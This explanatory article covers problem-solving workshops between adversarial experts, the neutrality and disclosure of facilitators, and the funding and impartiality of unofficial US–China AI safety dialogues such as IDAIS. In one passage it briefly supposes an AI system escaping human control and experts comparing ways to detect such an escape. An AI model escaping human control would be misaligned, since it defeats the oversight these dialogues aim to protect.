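# Third-party facilitators in workshops between adversarial experts

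## What a facilitated workshop between adversarial experts is

A facilitated workshop between adversarial experts is a small private meeting in which specialists from rival states or hostile groups work through a dispute with help from a third party. The participants speak for themselves, and their conclusions do not bind any government. Scholars began running such meetings in the 1960s to address wars and ethnic conflicts. More recently, American and Chinese specialists have held similar meetings on artificial intelligence, and the safety of advanced AI systems has become one of their main subjects.

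The academic name for the meeting is a problem-solving workshop. Rouhana (2000), in *Interactive Conflict Resolution*, calls it the main tool of a wider practice, and he takes his definition of that practice from the psychologist Ronald Fisher. In Fisher's definition a small group of unofficial representatives of states or identity groups, locked in a destructive conflict, hold problem-solving discussions under an impartial third party of social scientists who also practice what they study. ("Impartial" here means that the third party treats the sides even-handedly.)

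Suppose an American expert demands that Chinese laboratories publish their safety tests, and a Chinese expert refuses. They move from arguing to problem-solving when they ask what the American is afraid will go unnoticed, what the Chinese expert is afraid will leak, and whether some way of reporting results would ease one fear without increasing the other. Nobody has to concede anything to do this, which is why the method's developers insisted that a workshop was neither a negotiation nor a rehearsal for one. Workshops run in parallel with diplomacy, and Rouhana thinks it naive to treat them as an alternative to it.

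### Track II, Track 1.5 and governments

Diplomats classify talks between states by track. In Track I, governments talk to governments. A Track II dialogue is an unofficial meeting, often run by a think tank or university, where people from rival states speak for themselves and not for their governments. A Track 1.5 dialogue also includes some government officials, who take part in a personal capacity so they can listen or try out ideas without committing their ministries to them.

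An unofficial meeting can carry a government's messages, and an experienced participant will assume that some of what she hears is such a message. Direct talks between the US and Chinese militaries stopped after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. Sarah Beran was the top China official on the National Security Council at the time. In *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, an NPR story republished by KPBS, she recalls that her side floated ideas in Track II dialogues about the level and topics of resumed military talks, then took those ideas back into formal channels. Presidents Biden and Xi restored the talks in 2023.

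Track II talks also need some support from the governments on both sides to work, Scott Kennedy told the same reporters. Kennedy takes part in a dialogue at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Some participants find the Trump administration less engaged with the talks than previous administrations were.

### Who may decide what

Four kinds of outsider take part in disputes, and the simplest way to tell them apart is by what each has the power to decide.

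An arbitrator decides the dispute, and the parties have normally agreed beforehand to accept the decision. A mediator cannot decide the dispute but works directly on the terms of a settlement, and may carry offers between the parties, suggest a compromise and press both sides to accept it. In a Vienna diploma thesis, *Interactive Conflict Resolution Using Herbert C. Kelman's Approach "Interactive Problem Solving"*, Winkler (2013) describes mediation as the most frequent form of third-party intervention and notes that the mediator can be a person, an organization or a state.

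A facilitator decides only how the conversation runs, such as who speaks next, when to break and which question the group should take up before lunch, and does not decide the outcome. The convener starts the dialogue, finds the money and issues the invitations. This gives the convener a good deal of power, which is easy to miss because the convener uses most of it before the workshop starts. One organization may do both jobs, and it may also share the convener's decisions with a co-convener, usually from the other side, who then has a say over invitations, agenda or venue.

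Suppose the experts disagree about whether a laboratory that loses control of a model should have to alert the other country within a day. An arbitrator would rule on the question. A mediator might propose a three-day deadline and discuss it privately with each delegation. A facilitator could ask each side what it would do with the news in the first 24 hours, and would let the disagreement stand if it remained. The convener could call another meeting and invite people who have handled such emergencies.

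### Burton, Kelman and Fisher

The method goes back to John Burton, an Australian academic in London who had run his country's foreign ministry in the 1940s. In 1965 he brought together a panel of social scientists and people from Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore, whose governments were then in an undeclared armed conflict. He did the same for Greek and Turkish Cypriots the following year. Burton called the procedure "controlled communication". He thought that governments in conflict misread each other, and that scholars who had studied many conflicts could help the parties see where.

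As Rouhana describes Burton's ambitious model, decision makers would designate the participants, who would reach a solution and relay it back to the decision makers.

Herbert Kelman, an American social psychologist, took part in the Cyprus meeting and spent the following decades adapting the approach, above all with Israelis and Palestinians. He called his version interactive problem solving. Kelman looked for people with political influence in their own communities and gave them a confidential setting in which nothing they said committed anyone. He hoped that they would carry new ideas into political debate and government decisions, a process the literature calls transfer. He did not expect them to reach a settlement themselves. Ronald Fisher had meanwhile developed third-party consultation. In his model, the outsider is a consultant who knows about conflict and groups, helps the parties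 diagnose their relationship, and leaves the substance of the dispute to them.

All three men were what the field calls scholar-practitioners, researchers on conflict who also run workshops. Combining the two roles mattered to them because they used theory to decide what to try in a workshop and used the results to test the theory. It also explains why they liked academic settings. Accepting an invitation to a university seminar commits nobody to anything, and a participant who came under attack at home could say that he had gone to discuss ideas with professors. Academic norms helped too, since people in a seminar earn approval for asking why the other side holds a view, which they usually don't in a negotiation.

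One drawback was that the people reporting how well the workshops had gone were often the scholars who ran them. Rouhana warns that practitioners have cognitive and motivational reasons to overestimate their own effect.

### From the room to the conflict

Rouhana's remedy is to make practitioners explain how a workshop is supposed to help. He divides this explanation into three parts: the workshop's methods, the changes they should produce in participants ("microobjectives"), and the effect on the conflict outside ("macrogoals"). The causal links from methods to microobjectives and from microobjectives to macrogoals each need their own argument and evidence.

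The methods include the agenda, the choice of participants, the make-up of the third party, how actively it steers, and the level at which people talk. Rouhana found that practitioners used the same name for work at quite different levels. Some work on the intrapsychic level, where participants face their own anxiety and anger toward the other side and the talk may turn to healing and forgiveness. Others work on the interpersonal level, addressing stereotypes and misperceptions among the people present. On the intergroup level, participants analyze the conflict between their societies and what each would need from a political solution, and mutual trust is useful only as a means to that analysis. Rouhana and Kelman emphasized intergroup analysis in their own workshops, while colleagues working in the same framework cared more about personal experience and the expression of emotion.

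The changes sought in participants vary just as much. Aims in published reports include psychological ones such as forgiveness, interpersonal ones such as weaker stereotypes, political ones such as new ideas for a particular problem, and educational ones such as skill in negotiation. In experimental terms, the workshop is the independent variable and the change in participants is the dependent variable, so a practitioner ought to be able to predict which method will produce which change. Rouhana found that most practitioners after Burton had left the workshop's effect on the conflict undefined or very general.

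In a workshop on AI, the facilitator might ask each delegation to describe the accident it would most want to hear about from the other country. By the end, the experts might agree on a list of what counts as a serious incident, which the two governments later adopt for their own use. The chain from method to participants to policy breaks if the experts are polite but leave with their views unchanged, or if they are persuaded but no official will listen to them. The subject is current. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary by 玉渊谭天 on the official US-China talks due in November 2026, puts a shared definition of "major risk" first among the expected topics.

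The scheme leaves out the use of dialogue as a channel for ideas. When Beran's colleagues floated ideas about military talks in Track II meetings, those ideas could affect policy without changing any participant's mind. A success of that kind would come from the dialogue's role as a channel, so it isn't evidence that facilitated analysis works.

### When the subject is a technology

Burton and Kelman developed their method for peoples at war or close to it. A workshop on AI differs from theirs in who attends, what they have to settle and what they disagree about.

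Kelman wanted participants with political influence, but organizers of a technical dialogue want people who know how AI systems fail and how to test them. Such people may have no access to ministers, which weakens the link between participants and policy. Their knowledge is also part of what the two countries are competing over. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) reports that former American officials recommended official safety talks partly because the United States would learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. A Chinese engineer who reads that has a reason to say less, whatever the facilitator does.

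The experts also have no war to settle, and most of the harm they discuss lies in the future and could fall on both countries. Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology who attended several Track II discussions in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026, told NPR that she hears "a sense of shared vulnerability" in them. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) goes further, arguing that experts in the two countries already share a very general understanding of harmful uses and reasonable countermeasures. If this is right, experts in a workshop have less misunderstanding to clear up than the participants in Burton's meetings had, and more detail to work out.

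The two governments still have a real dispute. The United States restricts chip exports and accuses Chinese firms of copying American models, while China rejects the accusation and sees a plan to hold it back. Experts can agree about the science while their governments continue to fight about chips. Some measures can work despite this dispute because they require very little trust. Peace researchers distinguish conflict management, which contains a dispute without changing either side's position, from conflict resolution. The alert system for AI incidents that the United States proposed in September 2026 is a form of conflict management. In The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argued in its favor that the two sides need not establish strategic trust first. A workshop has the harder aim of changing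 how people understand the dispute.

Experts on the same side may also disagree with each other. Israelis and Palestinians each had internal disagreements, but everyone knew that the division between the two sides mattered most. On AI, it is much less clear which division matters most. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes President Trump calling the technology "almost completely good", Meta's chief AI officer warning against handing society over to AI, and a member of Congress who wants to ban artificial superintelligence. An American who fears losing control of advanced systems may find her closest ally in the Chinese delegation and her sharpest critic in her own. A facilitator who gives the two countries equal time could still, without noticing, let one view of the risk dominate the meeting.

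### The unofficial US–China dialogues on AI

The oldest dialogue in the table below dates from 2019, when the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy began convening experts on AI in national security. MacCarthy and Schonander credit the dialogue with helping to lay the groundwork for an official US–China meeting in Geneva in May 2024.

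The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organization best known for its work in the Middle East, had convened two private meetings on AI in the same city in 2023, separately from that official one. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff of the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had met experts from Tsinghua and other Chinese state-backed institutions there.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together Chinese and Western scientists, not all of the latter American. *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, by the research organization FAR.AI, lists the venues of the early meetings. FAR.AI incubated the Safe AI Forum, which organizes the series and moved toward independence in the second half of 2024.

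| Dialogue | Convener | Host or venue | Years | Public statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings–Tsinghua | Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy | The two conveners | Since 2019 | Brookings report in 2026 on AI risks from non-state actors |
| Geneva meetings | Shaikh Group | Geneva | July and October 2023 | None reported |
| IDAIS-Oxford | FAR.AI with the Safe AI Forum's later founders | Ditchley Park, England | October 2023 | Yes: call for global action |
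| IDAIS-Beijing | Safe AI Forum, then within FAR.AI | Aman Summer Palace, Beijing | March 2024 | Yes: red lines for AI development |
| IDAIS-Venice | Safe AI Forum | Casa dei Tre Oci, Venice | September 2024 | Yes: AI safety as a "global public good" |
| IDAIS-Shanghai | Safe AI Forum with Chinese partners | Shanghai | July 2025 | Yes: human control of advanced AI |
| National Committee dialogues | National Committee on U.S.-China Relations | Not announced | Active in 2026 | None reported |
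| CSIS economic dialogue, which includes AI | CSIS | Not announced | Active in 2026 | None reported |

The last column makes dialogues that publish look better than those that don't, because a joint statement is visible, while a quiet series can run for years and leave little trace. Sacks values the quiet kind because people talk more candidly when they don't have to reach a consensus that would become public. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, told NPR that years of quiet Track II dialogue made it possible for the two presidents to agree in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. He was judging work he took part in, and nobody can test whether the presidents would have agreed without it.

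If IDAIS met in 2026, the meeting drew little press coverage. The National Committee, a nonprofit active in exchanges with China since 1972, was planning its next session in September 2026. Beran, its incoming president, expected the session within a couple of months and wanted to use whatever Trump and Xi said together as an opening. Very little is public about how any of these conveners run their meetings, so it is hard to tell how much of Burton's or Kelman's method they use.

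Official talks resumed in 2026. Trump and Xi raised the idea in Beijing in May, and in September China's Commerce Ministry confirmed that a first round had taken place within the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*), but VOA notes that no written statement after the talks included this. The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November (UDN, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*), but whether it took place is unconfirmed.

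## Impartiality, neutrality and what a facilitator must disclose

Fisher's definition of a workshop calls for an impartial third party, and many writers on mediation use "impartial" and "neutral" interchangeably. They usually have three requirements in mind. According to the law professor Greenebaum's *On Teaching Mediation* (1999), the literature commonly assumes that a mediator should be unbiased in attitude, impartial in behavior and free of any interest that the outcome would affect.

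Neutrality, impartiality and having no stake are worth distinguishing. Neutrality means having no opinion on the question under discussion, or at least voicing none. Impartiality means treating the sides even-handedly, whatever the facilitator thinks. Having no stake means that the facilitator's income, job and reputation do not depend on what the group concludes.

A retired weapons inspector who has argued in print for years that countries should tell each other about serious AI accidents within a day is not neutral on that question. She can still be impartial if she gives the experts who disagree with her the same time and patience as those who agree, and she has no stake if nobody will pay, promote or blame her for the result. A professional moderator who had never thought about AI before he took the job is neutral, but he may call on the Americans more often because he finds them easier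 to follow. He also has a stake in the result if his firm will win the contract for the next three meetings only if this one ends in a joint statement.

Participants can judge a facilitator's impartiality by watching how they are treated, but they cannot see the facilitator's opinions or stakes, so disclosure mostly concerns those. Even behavior takes some interpreting. *A Formal Framework for Mediator Mechanisms and Motivations*, a mathematical treatment of what mediators want, distinguishes a mediator who tries to help both parties together from one who becomes more eager to help one party as the other does better. Both are impartial, but the second may at times help only the party that is behind. A facilitator who spends an hour drawing out a delegation that has hardly spoken is acting much like the second mediator, and the other delegation may well resent it.

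### Keeping one's views private or declaring them

Roger Schwarz, an American writer on group facilitation, defines a facilitator as someone who is acceptable to every member of the group, has no authority over its decisions and is "substantively neutral". *Facilitating learning and change in groups and group sessions*, an introduction for educators, starts from his definition. Schwarz's facilitator may hold private views but stays curious about how the members' reasoning differs from them. According to the introduction, this neutrality is hard to maintain because almost any suggestion a facilitator makes will look to somebody like taking sides.

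In his 2015 handbook on Track II diplomacy, Peter Jones advises facilitators to be impartial but not neutral. They should treat participants fairly, and say what they think if they have a strong view. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for people organizing meetings between American and Chinese experts, brought his advice to the AI field. It also draws on Jones and another handbook in advising facilitators to be open about why they took the job, since participants who later discover an unexpected motive will trust them less. Guest and colleagues are unsure how far the advice applies to AI dialogues, because both handbooks deal mainly with violent conflict.

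Some of the disagreement comes from the setting. A consultant who helps a hospital merge two departments probably has no published opinion about the merger, so she can keep her views to herself. A facilitator who can follow a technical argument about testing AI models has probably written about the subject or signed an open letter, and the participants will have looked her up. If she claims to have no opinion, they will wonder what else she is leaving out. For a workshop of experts, then, Jones has the stronger position on disclosure.

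Schwarz is closer to right about what happens once the session starts. A facilitator who argues her own case then becomes a participant who also controls the speaking order. She can avoid this by stating her views when she invites people, repeating them briefly at the opening, and not raising them again.

A facilitator's opinions can still affect the workshop. Guest and colleagues want facilitators to supply technical findings that some participants may not know, and a facilitator's opinions can easily determine which ones she chooses. Participants who disagree with each other could choose the findings instead.

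### Partiality between the sides and partiality on the issue

A facilitator can be biased toward one country or toward one answer to the question under discussion, and these two biases cause different kinds of harm.

A facilitator can be partial between the sides or on the issue. Suppose American and Chinese experts hold a workshop on whether companies should publish the full parameters of their AI models so that anyone can run them, and each delegation includes both supporters of publication and people who think it reckless. A facilitator who trusts Americans more may have no view on publication, but she favors one side when she accepts an American's account of a test and asks a Chinese engineer for the data. Another facilitator treats the two delegations identically but lets his view that publication is reckless shape the agenda. He puts the session on misuse first, when everyone is fresh,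 and leaves the benefits of publication for the end of the day. Neither delegation can complain that it was treated worse than the other, because he has disadvantaged the supporters of publication in both.

Research on mediation rarely makes this distinction. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd 2003) presents a mathematical model in which a mediator is biased toward a party if she ranks the possible outcomes in the same order as that party does. This definition works well when two states quarrel over an island, because wanting the island to be British is in practice the same as favoring Britain. It stops working when members of the same delegation want different outcomes. The findings below therefore concern partiality between the sides and give little guidance about a facilitator who has a strong opinion that some people on each side share.

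### The case for a biased third party

Saadia Touval, an Israeli political scientist, argued in 1975 that an intermediary did not need to be impartial to be accepted by the parties or to do its job. In *International Mediation*, Zartman and Touval (1985) drew on eight cases, including Soviet mediation between India and Pakistan and Algerian mediation between the United States and Iran. They analyzed mediators as players in power politics who had their own interests and weighed potential gains against losses. In their view, a mediator gets results largely through leverage, the ability to reward or punish a party for its choices. The eight cases are enough to refute the claim that mediators must be disinterested, but they cannot establish how often biased mediators succeed.

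Kydd argues that bias might help even a mediator who has only information to give, because a party is more likely to believe a warning from a mediator on its side. He starts from two episodes. In 1982, after Argentina had seized the Falkland Islands, the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, had an envoy warn Argentina's leader, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight. "Why are you telling me this?" Galtieri replied. "The British won't fight." The warning was true, but Haig sympathized with Britain and would have had reason to give it even if it had been false. In 1999, while NATO was bombing Serbia, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade, and Russian officials told President Milosevic to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously. Milosevic accepted NATO's terms. Kydd thinks Milosevic believed the Russians because they were on his side, though he cites another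 scholar who doubts that Russia still supported Milosevic and that the invasion threat mattered much.

In the model, one side (the holder) already has what it wants and must decide how much to concede to an opponent who may or may not be ready to fight. The mediator has better, but imperfect, information than the holder. If she reports that the opponent is weak, the holder concedes less and war becomes more likely. A mediator who wants only to prevent war will therefore always report a strong opponent, so the holder has no reason to listen. A mediator who shares some of the holder's preferences doesn't want the holder to concede more than it must, so the holder can believe her when she recommends a concession. Too much bias also makes a mediator less credible, because one much more partisan than the holder would always call the opponent weak.

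Kydd recognizes that this creates a practical problem, because the friend a party trusts may know little about its opponent. Haig was well placed to judge British resolve because he was close to the British, but that closeness made him unconvincing in Buenos Aires.

### When a facilitator vouches for the other side

Haig had to persuade one side that the other was tough. Facilitators more often have to persuade one side that the other is honest, and the results for that task are different. *The Honest Broker* (Kydd, 2005), a draft of an article published the following year, presents a second model, in which two parties choose whether to cooperate and each fears that the other will exploit it. The mediator knows something about how trustworthy each party is and talks to each privately.

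A mediator who cares only about getting the parties to cooperate will say that both can be trusted whatever she knows, so neither believes her. If she is biased toward A, she doesn't want A to be cheated, so A can believe what she reports about B, but B can't believe what she reports about A because she would like A to get away with cheating. Both sides believe a single mediator only if she is what Kydd calls exploitation averse, meaning that she would prefer no deal to one in which either side exploits the other.

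Some numbers make the logic easier to follow. They are an illustration and simplify Kydd's model by looking at one side's decision. Side A is considering a commitment to share the results of failed safety tests with side B. A gains 1 if both sides keep the commitment, loses 2 if only A does, and gets 0 by declining. If *p* is the probability A assigns to B's good faith, the commitment is worth

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−2) = 3*p* − 2

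to A, which is positive only when *p* is above two thirds. A starts at 0.4. At that level it expects to lose 0.8 by committing, so it declines.

Now add a facilitator who has information about B. The table gives A's payoffs beside those of two possible facilitators.

| Outcome | Side A | Facilitator who wants A to commit in either case | Facilitator who suffers if A is cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
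| Both sides keep the commitment | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only A keeps it | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| A declines | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The facilitator who wants A to commit whether or not B is honest gains by vouching for B either way. A knows this, so it learns nothing from his assurance. It still puts the probability that B is honest at 0.4 and declines to commit, even when B is honest and the facilitator is telling the truth.

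The facilitator who would suffer if A were cheated has a reason to vouch for B when she thinks B honest and to warn A when she doesn't. If A knows this about her and her information is perfect, her assurance raises A's estimate to 1, and A commits. If she judges B correctly only four times in five, Bayes' rule gives A a new estimate of

(0.4 × 0.8) ÷ (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.32 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 0.73

which is still above two thirds. At seven times in ten the estimate comes to only 0.61, and A declines even though it considers her completely honest. She has to be right more than three quarters of the time to make a difference.

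A facilitator who understands the subject therefore has an advantage over one who only chairs well. She may be able to judge whether B could do what it promises. The political scientists Fey and Ramsay find that a mediator who has only the information the parties supply has no effect, whether biased or not. Kydd had already noted part of the difficulty, which is that a party that would bluff its opponent will also bluff a mediator the opponent trusts.

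The facilitator's reward for success also affects whether A should believe her. Suppose the facilitator who is right four times in five has received bad news about B, leaving a one in seven chance that B is honest. If she would gain more than six times as much from a successful deal as she would lose if B cheated A, her best choice is to vouch for B anyway, so A should stop believing her. Kydd gives President Clinton at Camp David in 2000 as an example of a mediator with a huge reward for success and little prospect of being needed again on that scale.

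In Kydd's account of peace talks, a mediator's aversion to exploitation comes from preferring a moderate settlement to a victory by either side. An honest broker therefore has an opinion about the outcome, and would be less believable without one. This lends some support to Jones's phrase "impartial but not neutral". It also makes the two models easier to reconcile, because the earlier one considers mediators who lean toward a party or don't care about the issue, but not those who want a settlement in between.

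### Insiders, agreements and leverage

Working with the same parties repeatedly can also make a mediator credible. Kydd shows that a moderately biased mediator will report honestly if she values future work with the parties and they would stop using her after she vouched for someone who then cheated.

In their study of Central America's peace process, *Mediating Conflict in Central America*, Wehr and Lederach (1991) found that parties in Nicaragua preferred mediators they already knew and trusted to strangers without ties to anyone. This relationship is known in Spanish as *confianza*, and Wehr and Lederach called such a mediator an "insider-partial". She has connections to the parties and will still live among them after the talks, so she has to face anyone she misled. Lederach had seen this first-hand as the only foreigner on a team that mediated in 1988 between the Sandinista government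 and the country's Indians, who had been in armed conflict since 1981, according to *Nicaragua's Homegrown Agents of Peace* (Mehuron, 1991). Roepstorff and Bernhard (2013), in *Insider Mediation in Peace Processes*, also treat an insider's closeness to the parties as an asset and contrast it with the distance that Western training courses recommend.

A foreign facilitator can commit to a series of meetings in which the same people can hold her to what she told them, even though she cannot become an insider by reading about *confianza*.

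Statistical evidence on mediator bias comes mostly from wars and international crises. Svensson (2009), in *Who Brings Which Peace?*, compared the contents of peace agreements brokered by neutral and biased mediators. He argues that neutral mediators chiefly want the war to end, so they tend to hurry the parties into an agreement even if its quality suffers. He argues that biased mediators make sure the agreement contains guarantees for their own side, or use their special access to that side. He concluded that neutral mediators did not generate the institutional provisions, such as power sharing, that outsiders value in a peace agreement.

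The comparison is difficult because biased and neutral mediators may get involved in different kinds of war. Svensson examined that selection as well as the agreements. One criticism, made in an essay on the website E-International Relations, is that studies favoring biased mediators measure success almost entirely by the agreements reached, often within a short period. This is a serious limitation for anyone running workshops, where participants may learn a great deal without signing anything. Still, the warning about haste applies to a facilitator whose funder expects a joint statement quickly.

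The larger difficulty in applying these studies to workshops is that facilitators lack the mediators' leverage. Most of the mediators represented governments or international bodies, and some could offer aid, withhold weapons or promise to police a ceasefire. Kydd cites a study of crises between 1918 and 1988 in which a state did worse when the mediator was its own ally, apparently because the ally could restrain it. A professor running a workshop has no such power. Facilitators can still use the findings about information and reputation, but even there bias works best in private conversation with the favored side, and most of a workshop takes place with both delegations listening.

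### What to disclose

A facilitator should disclose enough for participants to work out her incentives. She needs to tell them who is paying and on what conditions, any public position she has taken on the subject, and any past or present work for a government or company with an interest in it. She should also tell them what she will write afterwards, who will read it, and what her funder would count as a success.

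Judging by the models, a facilitator should also disclose what she would lose if the group reached a bad agreement, which people rarely think to mention. When George Mitchell began mediating in Northern Ireland, he assured the parties that his only interest was to be helpful. Kydd points out that, taken literally, this would have made him less credible, because a mediator who only wants an agreement will recommend any agreement. Saying which agreements he would refuse to support would have reassured the parties more.

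Disclosing an interest does not remove it, and a false disclosure can mislead participants until someone exposes it. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues argue in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* that mediators from democracies have more to lose by deceiving the parties, since a free press is more likely to find them out. A confidential workshop gives up much of that protection because journalists can't check what a facilitator told each delegation. Participants have to compare notes themselves, which they are more likely to do at a third meeting than at a first. Disclosure may also keep some participants away, because their employers won't let them attend after learning who is paying, but losing them beforehand does less damage than having them find out during the workshop.

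### Mixed teams and mixed money

When organizers can't find one facilitator whom everybody trusts, some put together a team. Herbert Kelman, a Jewish refugee from Vienna, and Nadim Rouhana, a Palestinian citizen of Israel, jointly ran a continuing workshop for Israelis and Palestinians in the early 1990s. Each could notice when a remark had wounded people from his own community and could privately tell a suspicious participant that the other was fair.

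The closest evidence from official diplomacy comes from *Bias and balance in civil war mediation* (Menninga, 2024), which examines mediation by several third parties. Menninga finds that balanced efforts, with some third parties biased toward each side, have particular advantages in producing peaceful outcomes. Part of the advantage she identifies lies in helping the parties commit to a settlement, which powerful outsiders are better placed to do than a pair of academics.

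Kydd's trust model gives a better reason to expect mixed teams, with one facilitator leaning toward each side, to help in a workshop, although he does not draw this conclusion himself. Each facilitator can be honest with the side she leans toward about the other side, so together they can reassure both. But if she knows the other side only through her colleague, she depends on someone who has a motive to make that side look good. Facilitators who have worked together for years can cope with this better than two who have just met.

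A team of mixed nationality can still be partial on the issue itself. An American and a Chinese facilitator who agree about which AI risks matter most will reinforce each other's opinion, even though their national loyalties balance. Organizers who want balance on the issue have to choose facilitators who disagree about it.

Funding raises the same problems. The Pugwash conferences, which from 1957 brought together scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain to discuss nuclear arms control, took much of their early funding from the industrialist Cyrus Eaton. Americans regarded Eaton as biased toward communism, and according to the historical work that Guest and colleagues cite, his money seems to have reduced the conferences' credibility in the United States. President Johnson's administration kept its distance because it feared being accused of dealing with communist stooges. Other critics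 thought the conferences were too hostile to communism, and groups on both sides avoided engaging with the conferences' ideas.

The Pugwash organizers answered that scientists, as scientists, could set aside their national and ideological loyalties for a while. Historians of the conferences doubt that the participants managed this, and the Soviet scientists in particular had close ties to their government. The same historians think the ideal was still somewhat useful because it gave people a reason to stay on good terms during the worst periods. It had little effect on outsiders, who judged Pugwash by its funder and guest list.

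A convener can draw on several funders, so that the series can survive the loss of any one, and can publish their names. If the money comes from both countries, critics in each may still object to the other country's share. Guest and colleagues recommend non-partisan foundations, mainly meaning ones without strong links to a political party or to a hawkish or dovish stance toward the countries taking part. That is a sensible test for partiality between the sides, but a foundation could pass it and still fund only people who share its view of AI risk. Adding more foundations with the same view would make the budget safer but wouldn't make the discussion more balanced.

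## Whether Western AI-risk organizations can convene US–China meetings impartially

The organizers of IDAIS, the best-known unofficial dialogue between Chinese and Western AI scientists, work full-time to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe. Such organizers can treat Chinese and American participants fairly and still hope that everyone leaves more worried about AI. The convener's opinion does little harm when the participants already accept that an AI system might escape human control and are comparing ways to detect an escape. It matters more when they disagree about whether the danger is real, because the convener has already taken a side.

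### Who the conveners are and who pays them

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that works on making AI systems trustworthy, organized and facilitated the first IDAIS meeting in October 2023. Its partners were the Ditchley Foundation, which holds conferences at the English house where the scientists met, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. The four conveners were Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal; Stuart Russell, who founded the Berkeley center; and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. In its announcement, *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), FAR.AI said the meeting was meant to build a shared understanding of the risks, advise intergovernmental talks, and encourage cooperation to prevent worst-case outcomes, including human extinction.

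The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley aims to turn AI research as a whole toward "provably beneficial systems", according to its release *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The release includes the meeting's joint statement, whose signatories believe that AI may pose an existential risk to humanity, meaning a risk to its survival or future, within decades. The series began with some balance between the countries, since two of its four conveners were Chinese, but with much less balance of views on AI risk, since all four signed the statement.

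The Safe AI Forum, which now runs the series, spent its first years inside FAR.AI, which handled its money and legal status. *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) announced that the separation was complete. It also said that the two organizations have "overlapping missions" and that FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, had joined the forum's board in a personal capacity. The Safe AI Forum's *Our mission* says the organization aims to drive global coordination that minimizes extreme AI risks and ensures that everyone shares the benefits. The forum also advises other nonprofits with matching aims.

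Two foundations have published records of their grants to the forum. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum operating expenses* lists two grants totaling $1,167,513 for work on AI policy, which the American grantmaker classed under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026, both specifically for IDAIS. Open Philanthropy supplied about 72 percent of the $1.6 million in these records. Not all the money came from AI-risk programs, since Packard filed its later grant under democracy, rights and governance, but the stated purpose of that grant was also to mitigate risks from AI. Neither foundation's records list a conclusion the scientists must reach, but an organization with these funders would find it awkward to report that extreme risk was a minor problem.

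The Shaikh Group, which convened the two Geneva meetings in 2023, is known for mediating, mostly in the Middle East, so its work does not depend on AI being dangerous. But it had its own aims for the meetings. Its chief executive, Salman Shaikh, told the Financial Times that he mainly wanted to underscore the vulnerabilities, risks and opportunities that come with the wide use of AI models. He hoped that recognizing them would lead to joint scientific work and eventually to global safety standards. IDAIS has similar aims, although Shaikh included opportunities and did not mention extinction. The Shaikh Group has not said publicly who paid for the meetings.

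General foreign-policy bodies have less trouble than AI-risk organizations staying impartial about AI risk, but more trouble convincing people that they are impartial between the US and China. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue concerns AI in national security, and the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations covers AI among many other subjects. Neither needs a particular view of AI risk to justify its existence. But both are American, and the National Committee's incoming president, Sarah Beran, used to run China policy at the White House. A Chinese participant may trust her knowledge of diplomacy and still wonder whom she will talk to afterwards.

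### What the organizers' own guide asks for

Guest, Aird and Heide's guide for organizers of AI safety dialogues is good evidence of how at least one IDAIS organizer thought about impartiality. It came out on 31 October 2023, the same day as the press release about the first IDAIS meeting. The release lists Fynn Heide, the guide's third author, as press contact, and he went on to lead the Safe AI Forum.

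Guest and colleagues want a dialogue that neither Americans nor Chinese see as biased for or against their country, and that has no association with either American political party. Their stated goal is to make such dialogues as effective as possible at reducing large-scale risks from AI, which conflicts with the first aim when a participant doubts those risks.

The conflict shows in their advice that facilitators keep participants on safety and away from military uses. They worry that discussing very powerful AI will make people eager to build it, and say they have repeatedly seen others react to warnings this way. The worry is reasonable, but the advice gives facilitators a reason to redirect an engineer who argues that the benefits outweigh the dangers, even though that may be the most important objection of the day.

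The advice on invitations has the same gap. Guest and colleagues ask organizers to include people with diverse views about the other countries, so that the group is not all hawks or all doves. But on AI, they want participants who are keen to improve safety, appreciate how hard the problem is and want to solve it. A courteous, well-informed expert who thinks the problem is mostly imaginary would meet none of these criteria.

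Guest and colleagues partly answer this by explaining that they chose one harm from AI because a meeting that covered every possible harm would treat each superficially. They also suggest measures to discuss, such as licenses for the largest training runs, safety evaluations before release, and tracking of large computing clusters, but tell organizers not to assume that these are desirable or feasible. Their model dialogue therefore leaves participants fairly free to debate remedies, but it takes the risk itself as given. A conference on preventing reactor accidents would also take the risk as given, but reactors have melted down, while qualified people still disagree about whether AI could kill or disempower everyone.

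### Agendas and guest lists

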